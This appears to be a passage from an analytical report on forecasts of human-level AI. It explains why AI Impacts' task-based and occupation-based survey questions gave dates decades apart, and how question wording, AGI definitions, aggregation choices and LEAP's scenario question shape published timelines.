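Respondents expected surgeon and AI researcher to become automatable later than any of the 39 tasks, and so later than HLMI. These forecasts are harder to explain away, because people already do both jobs and the work consists of tasks. Respondents gave truck driver and retail salesperson dates around the mid-2030s or earlier. Part of the HLMI–FAOL gap therefore appears even when respondents consider one occupation at a time, but only for difficult occupations.

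Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting these rates of progress forward without acceleration gives a median of 19 years to human level. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But it supports the earlier date only mildly, because a typical area is not the slowest one. If areas differ a lot, the five years between 19 and 24 is a short time for the slowest to reach human level.

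In the second result, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If HLMI arrived in 2047, AI would more likely than not be vastly better at every profession by 2077, nearly four decades before the 50% year for the weaker FAOL milestone. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the FAOL forecast also covers futures in which HLMI comes much later than 2047. But they suggest that respondents who were already thinking about HLMI did not expect the professions to take another seventy years.

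These results don't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because nobody gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL. A researcher who said 2047 for every task might well have said 2045 for all occupations, if asked. Each respondent also saw only four of the 39 tasks, so only about one in ten of those who dated HLMI would also have dated the Millennium problem.

But the results do rule out the possibility that every researcher had one fixed set of coherent beliefs and understood both questions as written. If that were true, each researcher would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any date, and so would the average of a large group. Random assignment gives the two groups nearly the same average beliefs, so a gap of 69 years could not appear. Either many respondents read the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them, or they had no settled forecast and formed one from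 what the survey showed them. Each explanation is probably true of some respondents.

### Explanations for the gap

The FAOL group considered five occupations before answering. That may have lengthened their estimates, although the experiments on unpacking found only modest effects for errands, and sometimes none. Merely considering examples can hardly be the reason, since two of the four named occupations had early dates, which might just as well have made FAOL seem close. The request for a final occupation is a more likely cause because it prompts people to look for the hardest case.

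If this explanation is right, the FAOL group's answers are more careful in one sense, because they consider the occupation that is hardest to automate. The HLMI group would have dated "every task" by thinking of typical tasks, which gives too early a date for a target that depends on the slowest one. The FAOL answers may still be no more accurate, because people can identify the hardest occupation and then badly misjudge when it will be automated.

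The sequence of questions may push respondents toward ever later answers. Someone who says 10 years for truck drivers and 40 for surgeons has to give a longer time for an occupation that will be among the last, and then at least as long for all occupations. Consistency requires some of this, but people may also add a generous step each time because they think they are expected to. Comparing the answers for the last occupation and FAOL would help detect this, since a large jump between them would be hard to justify when the respondent has just named one of the hardest jobs they could think of. The comparison would not show whether the earlier questions had already pushed the date of the last occupation too far out.

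The time needed for robots might explain the late date for surgeons and part of the gap between tasks and occupations, but not all of the gap. Respondents may have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. However, the HLMI definition doesn't exclude physical tasks, and the 39 tasks included folding laundry, assembling LEGO and wiring a house, so at least some respondents were reminded of physical work. The late date for AI researchers is stronger evidence against this explanation, because AI research is mostly a desk job, yet respondents expected it to be automated later than wiring a house.

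Some people may have answered about adoption instead of feasibility, despite the instruction, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works. They would then be expecting humans to keep jobs for decades after machines could do them better and more cheaply, which is not absurd for judges or priests. But people who were thinking about adoption should also have given late dates for truck drivers, whose replacement would need new vehicles, new laws and probably a fight with the unions, and those dates were early. AI companies would also be among the quickest employers to adopt an automated AI researcher.

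*The no-disruption instruction.* Only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group was free to allow for wars, bans and economic collapse. A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have had to expect. Suppose both groups had the same forecast for a world without disruption, and that a disruption would prevent full automation for good. The HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047. A straight line between the FAOL forecast's 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116 gives about 15% for 2047. If d is the chance of a disruption before then,

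0.50 × (1 − d) = 0.15,

so d is 70%. If disruptions only caused delays, the chance would have to be even higher. Few AI researchers can have believed this in 2023, and those who did should have given late dates for truck drivers too. The missing instruction could explain a few years of the gap at most.

Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short and clearly specified, like most of the 39 examples, while an occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with other people's vague requests and being responsible for the result. This explanation fits the pattern better than the others. It predicts late dates for AI researchers and surgeons, whose work requires much of this judgement, and earlier dates for truck drivers. It also fits the stretched timescale, because respondents asked about occupations would have been forecasting a harder kind of ability from the start.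 It does not obviously explain a gap as long as 69 years, so respondents' search for the last occupation to be automated probably contributed too.

The survey doesn't establish how much each of these mattered. Random assignment shows that something about the FAOL version, rather than who answered it, caused the later dates. But the versions differed in the target's name and definition, the instruction about disruption, and the questions that came before. To separate the effects of these differences, AI Impacts would have to vary each one independently. For instance, it could give some respondents the FAOL question with no occupations before it, and others the HLMI question after they had named the hardest task they could think of.

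The existing data allow one more test, because Grace and colleagues chose each respondent's four tasks at random. If examples shape what people understand by "every task", respondents who drew wiring a house and the Millennium problem before they dated HLMI should have given later dates than those who drew folding laundry and a high-school history essay. If the dates did not differ, that would count against the idea that examples drive the gap, but it would not test the effect of the special request for a last occupation.

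### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The question format also moved the dates. In 2023, HLMI respondents reached a 50% chance after 34 years if they answered on fixed-years forms and after 17 years if they answered on fixed-probabilities forms. Grace and colleagues found that fixed-years forecasts were later in all three surveys. The headline year of 2047 combines the two formats. It would have been about 2057 with only fixed-years answers, or about 2040 with only fixed-probabilities answers.

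The change since the previous survey does not depend on the format. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the two formats gave when combined in 2022. Readers can therefore trust the direction of the change in researchers' expectations, provided that the mix of formats stays the same from one survey to the next.

Tversky and Kahneman found that when people judge a named value, their probabilities are pulled towards 50%. This cannot be the whole reason, because the pull raises probabilities below 50% and lowers those above it but leaves 50% unchanged, so the median year should stay the same. Doubts about whether a milestone will ever happen may also contribute, since they are easier to express on a fixed-years form. People may also prefer small round numbers of years. The surveys do not test either idea.

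The gap between the question formats is even larger for FAOL. The median answer was 70 years to a 50% chance when researchers were given fixed probabilities, and a 10% chance within 50 years when they were given fixed years. If the chance of arrival is the same each year until FAOL happens, 50% after 70 years implies 39% within 50 years, about four times the other group's median. Under the same assumption, 10% within 50 years implies a wait of about 330 years for a 50% chance.

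The 330 years is not a credible forecast. Fifty years was the longest period on the form, so nobody in that group gave an estimate for later years, and a different assumption about those years would give a very different number. The published FAOL date of 2116 has the same weakness. It was 93 years away in 2023, and for half of the respondents it depends on a curve extended far beyond the last date they considered. The HLMI date of 2047 is much better supported, because it falls inside the 40 years that the form covered.

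A date-range split inherits these problems. The table converts the two HLMI medians into splits, again assuming a constant yearly chance.

| HLMI forecast, 2023 | By 2040 | 2041–2057 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fixed-probabilities answers | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| From fixed-years answers | 29% | 21% | 50% |

These answers come from random halves of the same population, so the difference between the rows is due to how the question was asked. A reader who saw only the first split would plan for an even chance of reaching the milestone within 17 years, while a reader who saw only the second would consider that fairly unlikely.

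AI Impacts did not ask for date-range splits, so nobody knows which row a real split would resemble. A split is more like a fixed-years question, since the surveyor names the dates and the respondent supplies the probabilities. That suggests later forecasts than a fixed-probabilities question would give. But a form with many early ranges leads respondents to put more probability on early dates, and the two effects could partly cancel. Until somebody tests this, analysts who calculate a split from another format should note which format they used. It is also unsafe to treat a difference between a split from one survey and a median year from another as a change of opinion.

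Some respondents already seem to split their probability across date ranges. In the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues count 67 people whose three probabilities summed to 100 and who had given falling probabilities elsewhere in the survey. The preprint had counted seven. These people are a small part of the sample, but the date-range split might well be clearer for them.

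### Later surveys and what has happened since

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, quotes its median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem, which was about 2054. The 2023 survey's forecast of 27 years had implied about 2050, so researchers had moved this date slightly later. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the fourth survey, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

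Few other forecasters did better. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, one quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a newer question, which defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, though only on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The AI may cost up to five times as much as a human. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. They gave a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

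These dates are far closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one, even though the question is about occupations. We would expect this if physical work had made the FAOL date later. But the evidence is weak, because the panel's definition also lets AI fail at the hardest tenth of each job, and the experts answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. The dates do show that asking about occupations does not always produce a forecast in the next century.

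The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open. In November, Lifland and colleagues went much further than the panel, forecasting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027.

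That forecast fits badly with the 2023 order. Respondents then dated two named occupations, one of them AI research, later than every task on the list, and the task they dated last was the Millennium problem. AI now seems to have solved one such problem, and Lifland and colleagues expect it to be able to take over AI research soon. If the solution and the forecast both prove correct, the researchers in 2023 misjudged which milestones would be slow, as well as how slow they would be. Readers can detect the first kind of mistake from an answer to "which occupation will be among the last?" but not from a year such as 2047 or 2116.

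## How definitions and question wording decide which milestone comes last

Which milestone comes last depends on both the forecaster's view of what AI still lacks and the surveyor's definition of the target capability. If the definition includes a physical task, the last milestone may be a robot that can do it. If the definition excludes physical work, the same forecaster may expect the last milestone to be AI mastering the hardest office job, or a panel of experts agreeing that it has.

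### One system, four tests

The Metaculus question on general AI has an unusually short list of requirements. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, asked for the date when a single AI system could do four things. In the wording of early 2026, the system has to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it as a computer
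- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields of knowledge
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

In early December 2026, the combined estimate of about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus was 15 April 2030. They had given almost the same date in February 2025, moved it to October 2033 by autumn, and moved it back during 2026. The date is still very uncertain. Earlier in 2026, when the median was November 2030, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

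Metaculus has not resolved the question, so it has not accepted any system as meeting all four criteria. The Turing test and the model car task are more likely to be the obstacles than the knowledge and programming tests, which leading models can probably pass because they now solve much harder problems, including open ones in mathematics.

An AI might not pass the Turing test even if it were capable enough. Critics have pointed out that a judge can identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, because the chatbot will refuse. Someone would have to build a version that pretends to be human and devote researchers' time and computing power to the test. AI companies may not want to do this, in which case reaching the last milestone would depend on someone deciding to take part.

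The rules make such a delay less likely, because a demonstration is only one way to settle the question. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, lists two others: a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system can meet the criteria, and a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts. Whichever comes first counts. The recorded date is when the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes later.

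Commenters have said that the Turing test and the model car could each delay the date for general AI. Forecasts from October 2025 suggest that neither was solely responsible. Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of May 2029 for AI passing a long adversarial Turing test, and a 75% chance that it would pass by October 2033, which was the median date for general AI. Together, these forecasts imply a 25% chance that AI would not have passed the Turing test by October 2033, and a 25% chance that it would have passed but failed some other criterion. This calculation is rough because only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, and its rules may have differed from those in the general AI question.

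Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot. When the median for general AI was November 2030, the median for the weaker target was September 2027. The robot requirement may explain much of this gap, but the questions differ in other ways too. The weaker one's SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. One critic thought that current leading models were very unlikely to meet this condition and that their developers would be reluctant to reveal what they had trained on. This rule could therefore delay the recorded date until long after AI had the required abilities.

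Barnett's requirement of a "unified" system can delay the date as well. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, report its progress aloud while it builds the car. If one company's chatbot passes the Turing test and another's robot builds the car, the question stays open until one system can do both. If T(s, i) is the date when system s meets criterion i, the target's date is

T = the minimum over s of [the maximum over i of T(s, i)].

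This is never earlier than the date by which every criterion has been met by some system or other, and it may be much later.

Other critics think the criteria are too easy. All four tests are short, so an AI system might pass them and still be unable to do office work that takes weeks. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question won't be general enough for the market's author to call it AGI. A defender of the criteria replied that one system able to do four such different things, without special training for them, could probably do many others. It is unclear how many forecasters use the criteria. Some may be giving a date for their own idea of AGI, and changing the criteria would have little effect on their answers.

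### Most milestones instead of all of them

A surveyor can stop a single slow milestone from deciding the date by requiring most of the milestones instead of all of them. Suppose a target has ten independent milestones, and each has an 80% chance of being reached by a certain date. The chance that AI has reached all ten is

0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%.

If nine are enough, the chance of reaching exactly nine counts too. Any of the ten could be the missing one, so the total is

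0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 37.6%.

The table's last column gives the target's median date if each milestone's probability instead rises linearly from 0% at the end of 2029 to 100% at the end of 2039.

| Milestones required | Chance when each has 80% | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10.7% | spring 2039 |
| At least nine | 37.6% | spring 2038 |
| At least eight | 67.8% | spring 2037 |

The difference can be far larger if one milestone is much slower than the others. If nine milestones will arrive by 2032 and the tenth in 2060, a target that requires all ten is met in 2060, and one that requires only nine is met in 2032. Using the last milestone's date for the looser target would be 28 years too late. If the definition says "all", the target's median can't be earlier than the latest component median, but if it says "most", it can be.

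Shared causes reduce the difference between the chance of reaching nine milestones and the chance of reaching all ten. If the ten always arrived together, both chances would be 80%.

One survey asked economists, AI experts and forecasters for the probability that, by the end of 2030, a commercially available household robot could reliably do at least four of five chores: the dishwasher, the laundry, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming. Laundry, which had to include the whole process from hamper to wardrobe, might well be the last chore robots master, but a robot could meet the definition without it. If each chore had an independent 80% chance, the chance of at least four would be 73.7%, compared with 32.8% for all five.

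Requiring a good average has a similar effect. In the wording that Manifold copied, the Metaculus question required at least 75% on every subject in the knowledge test as well as an average of 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the page from February 2026, when only the average requirement remained. If a system scored 93% on 49 of a test's 50 subjects and 50% on the last, its average would be 92.1%. It would pass under the newer wording but fail under the older one because of the 50% score.

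There is little good evidence on how much the word "most" changes the dates people give. A February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security asked AI safety leaders about AGI, using a 90% threshold instead of "all". The middle half of their median years ran from about 2032 to 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked about every task or all occupations, the middle half ran from about 2045 to after 2120. One reader suggested that the more practical threshold had reduced the uncertainty roughly tenfold.

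Another reader thought the difference was mostly due to who answered, which seems more likely. AI Impacts surveyed a broad sample of AI researchers, while the 2026 results came from 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. These 59 had all agreed to make their answers public. They also answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a lot.

The narrow range measures how much the 59 respondents' medians differed, not how confident each respondent was. People can agree on a median while each is very unsure of it. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for artificial superintelligence put the 10% date in 2027 and the 90% date in 2195, while Eli Lifland's put them in 2028 and 2165.

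A clean comparison would give each wording to a random half of the same group, or give both wordings to everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came close to the second design in 2018, when they asked the same people about different shares of paid tasks and got more "never" answers for the larger share.

### LEAP's definition of AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, ran its eighth survey in the spring of 2026. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but only on 90% of the tasks.

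Suppose there were ten such occupations, all with the same number of tasks. AI that could do 90% of the tasks in each would meet the definition. AI that could do every task in nine occupations and none in the tenth would not, although it could also do 90% of all the tasks. Forecasters can therefore ignore the hardest 10% of tasks in each occupation, but they still have to estimate when AI will reach 90% in the occupation where that takes longest.

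The cost requirement could also be the last one met. If AI did everything well but cost ten times as much as human labor, its cost would still have to fall to LEAP's limit of five times. HLMI has a stricter limit, since it has to be cheaper than human workers.

In a footnote to the institute's summary of the results, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives a second definition of AGI, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter about quality, since AI has to beat the best person and not just the 90th percentile. But it is looser about coverage, because AI could fail at an entire occupation and still qualify. Anyone who relied on the footnote would misunderstand what the panelists were forecasting.

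The panel's median year of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that they won't agree by then moves the median to the late 2050s. The overall forecast is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100.

This calculation is only rough, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three experts give 95%, 80% and 40% for agreement before 2100. If agreement does come by then, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of coming by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 47.5%, 16% and 36%, with a median of 36%. If the second and third experts swapped their figures for 2050, that median would be 47.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each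 panelist's answers before taking the median.

The forecast dates may well be too late. Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that experts had underestimated that progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

LEAP's experts had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, twenty years before their conditional median for AGI. Such a system would still fall well short of replacing a software engineer, but the gap is long enough to suggest that they expected something other than programming to hold AGI up.

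The same survey included a question about which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. This is close to asking which milestone will come last, and the panel's medians imply roughly a four-in-five chance that AGI will not have been recognized by then. The institute's published highlights mention the question but give only the dates for AGI, not the obstacles behind them. Another LEAP survey included a question about what share of expert panelists would still consider each of several cognitive limitations serious at the end of 2030.

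### Agreement as a further requirement

AI can meet every technical requirement in LEAP's definition before most panelists agree that it has. The panelists may need time to try the system, or may argue about what counts as an occupation. If they never agree too early, agreement comes at the same time as AGI or later:

T_agreement ≥ T_AGI.

The delay could be long, because people disagree even about what present AI can do. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) discusses a LEAP description of slow progress by 2030, in which AI can, among other things, do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs and anything a competent human assistant can do in an hour. Bouchard later put the chance of AI having all the listed abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. A LEAP report co-author replied that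 some people thought AI had them already.

A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some indirect evidence about recognition. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave 2060 as the median year for a system that meets criteria much like Barnett's, and experts gave 2046. Participants also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while experts gave 45.5% and 85%. Linear interpolation between those dates puts the median at about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts.

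Superforecasters expected the philosopher Nick Bostrom to recognize AGI 17 years after the technical target was met, and experts expected him to do so ten years after. Some of that gap could reflect the difference between "AGI" and a list of tests, or the chance that Bostrom dies or doesn't comment. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the question about him.

A panel can also make the opposite mistake and announce AGI too early. Its verdict can then arrive without AGI, so it is no longer an extra requirement. A forecaster has to allow for both errors, and their answer alone doesn't show how large they expected either to be.

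### Best match and the 23% figure

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, included a question about bundles of abilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, sets out scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional human help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and household robots can repair the plumbing while they do the dishes.

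Panelists were asked about the scenario "best matching the general level of AI progress". This is a much weaker condition than matching every detail of the rapid scenario, which would require AI to meet many milestones. If AI had transformed research and programming by 2030 but robots still struggled with dishes, panelists could reasonably choose "rapid".

Suppose the scenarios cover five areas, such as research and robotics, and each has an independent 35% chance of rapid progress. If panelists choose "rapid" as the best match whenever at least three areas progress rapidly, the chance that they choose it is 23.5%, while the chance that all five areas progress rapidly is 0.5%. Correlation between the areas would narrow the gap, but a best-match answer would still count futures in which some of the listed abilities are missing.

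The question also had no "none of these" option, so respondents who expected a future outside the range of the scenarios still had to pick the best match. Someone who expected AI to stagnate, for instance, had to choose slow progress. Bouchard thought this could anchor respondents on fast progress, because even the slow scenario was ambitious. Metaculus forecasters, for example, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The LEAP author answered that the panelists understood what "best matching" meant and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes better. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. Testing for anchoring would require giving other respondents a different set of scenarios.

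The white paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal built on Bouchard's criticism and showed that the institute had mixed up three questions. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", but the main text described the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, and a footnote described them as probabilities that panelists would choose "rapid".

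These questions have different correct answers even for one person with fixed beliefs. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster thinks that the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and with 20% probability if it weren't. The chance of that verdict is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

For the percentage of panelists, titotal supposes that about 86% would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and about 20% if it weren't.

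| Question | Answer in titotal's example |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

The last figure is the average of the two possible percentages, weighted by their probabilities, and it is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who answered 23% to LEAP's actual question would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. If the forecaster had misread the question as one about rapid progress itself, the 23% would be their probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Others probably did too, since the question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages.

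Bouchard's volcano comparison shows when the answers can be read as probabilities. If a surveyor asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted, the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who sees a 51% chance of an eruption and reports the average of these outcomes will answer 51%, which is also the probability. But a forecaster who reports the more likely outcome will answer 100%. AI panelists will also be far less unanimous about "rapid progress" than volcanologists are about an eruption.

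The institute corrected the white paper by early December 2025. The revised text says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers also defended the question, saying they wanted one they could score in 2030 from the panel's answers, since people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a stubborn panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still give useful information by predicting what the others will say. Karger also pointed out that the white paper's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the report as a whole.

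These are good reasons to include such a question, but it can't replace a direct one. As titotal pointed out, somebody who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening, or that the panelists will answer at random whatever happens. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario, and then asking a separate question about the panel's likely verdict, which the institute could score.

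A later survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters used the same scenarios but asked for the probability that the panel would most often choose each one as the best match. It told respondents to account for both their own uncertainty about AI and possible disagreement among the experts. Because these probabilities are about the panel's choice, a forecast of when household robots will be able to fix plumbing would still require a separate question.

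## Combining, scoring and revising the forecasts

Surveyors who combine respondents' dates for each milestone before taking the latest date can publish a forecast that no respondent believes. Suppose a target capability requires milestones A and B. One forecaster expects A in 2028 and B in 2040, while another expects A in 2040 and B in 2028, so both expect the target in 2040. Averaging their dates for each milestone gives 2034 for both A and B. The surveyor would then report 2034 for the target, six years before either forecaster expects it.

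Averaging people's dates for each required milestone and then taking the latest average can give too early a date for the target, but never too late a date. Each person's target date is at least as late as their date for A, so the average target date is at least as late as the average date for A, and the same holds for B. Using medians can be even worse. For example, if three forecasters each expect a different one of three milestones in 2040 and the other two in 2028, the median date for every milestone is 2028, although all three people expect the target in 2040.

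With probabilities, the error can make the result too high or too low. If the first two forecasters are certain of their dates, the average probability by 2034 is 50% for A and 50% for B. Multiplying these gives 25% for the target, which both forecasters consider impossible by then. Suppose instead that one forecaster dates both milestones to 2028 and the other dates both to 2040. The milestone averages and their product are the same, but the average of the two forecasts for the target is 50%.

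AI researchers disagree about which milestone will come last. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, 91 people named one in computing and mathematics, 77 one in science, 56 one in healthcare, 49 one in management and 39 one in arts, sports or media. If a surveyor averaged the dates for each occupation, the people who don't expect that occupation to be last would pull the average earlier than the dates given by those who do. A surveyor should therefore work out each person's forecast for the whole target before combining forecasts across people.

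### Means, medians and fitted curves

The AI Impacts surveys avoid this error because respondents forecast the whole target directly. Analysts still have to choose how to combine the forecasts. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of respondents' probabilities. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data used the median instead. It also pooled the answers about every task (HLMI) with those about all occupations (FAOL), weighting the two questions equally.

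| Combined forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 in the middle row comes from Adamczewski's code. The published date was 2116.)

The pooled forecast reaches 80% before either of the separate ones because of the median; pooling alone could not have this effect. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median always gave later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, which made the combined forecast look more confident. A few people who expect AI very soon can raise the mean in the early years, and a few who doubt it will ever arrive can keep the mean low for centuries, but neither group moves the median much.

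The choice matters most for forecasts about all occupations, where opinion is extremely polarized. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. A mean of about 50% around those years therefore combines two opposing groups, and few researchers in either group would put the probability near 50%. Answers about all tasks were less skewed and never formed two such clusters.

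Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether the analyst combines probabilities or years, and reports very low confidence that it is an improvement. The obvious alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives 5%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the combined forecast 0%.

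The practical reason to pool the two questions is that it makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. Of seven recent articles that cited a date from the survey, six gave only the date for every task. But pooling mixes two wordings that respondents clearly understood differently, so 2073 is best read as the forecast of someone who can't tell which wording to trust. Adamczewski recommends publishing two points on the curve and the range of opinion, instead of the median year alone. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

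The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the survey's gamma curves with curves that pass through all three of each respondent's points, even though at least 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor. The gamma curves sometimes matched two of the points exactly and missed the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

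That is reassuring about the middle of the forecast but not about its far end, because the year 2843 in the table depends heavily on the assumption, built into the gamma curves, that the milestone will eventually arrive.

### After a milestone arrives

A forecast for the whole target should change when AI reaches one of its component milestones, and the size of the change depends on which one. The hypothetical office-work forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of mastering week-long work by the end of 2032, a 60% chance of mastering learning on the job and a 40% chance of mastering live client work. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 21.6%. News that AI has mastered week-long work raises that chance only to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, because the forecaster already expected it, while the same news about live client work raises it to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

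The second forecaster swaps the probabilities for learning on the job and client work. This forecaster has the same date-range split as the first but should react differently.

| Chance of the whole target by end of 2032 | First forecaster | Second forecaster | First forecaster, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 21.6% | 21.6% | 32.1% |
| AI masters week-long work | 24% | 24% | 35.7% |
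| AI masters learning on the job | 36% | 54% | 53.5% |
| AI masters live client work | 54% | 36% | 80.2% |

If AI mastered client work tomorrow, the first forecaster's median, estimated by straight-line interpolation, would move from mid-2037 to the second half of 2032, and the second forecaster's only to mid-2035. A surveyor who had kept only the two splits could not predict these shifts and would have to ask both forecasters again.

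The last column uses the earlier example in which AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly. Its figures come from a rule that holds however the milestones are related:

P(all by t, given C by t) = P(all by t) / P(C by t).

AI can't reach the target without C, so learning that C has arrived rules out only futures in which the target was impossible. Dividing the target's probability by 40% multiplies it by 2.5, whether or not there is a shared cause.

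The shared cause does change the forecast for the other milestones. If the milestones are independent, news that client work has arrived leaves the probability of learning on the job at 60%. With the shared cause, the same news raises the probability that research is going fast from 50% to 87.5%, which raises the probability of learning on the job to 82.5%. These figures assume the forecaster learns only that client work arrives by the end of 2032. Arrival in 2027 would be stronger evidence of fast research, and the other probabilities should rise further.

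### Two famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides a real example of a milestone that came decades early. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or one like it, "without more input from humans" in about 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2040, but only a 20.4% chance by 2030.

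AI had helped solve two of them by November 2026. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it by working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

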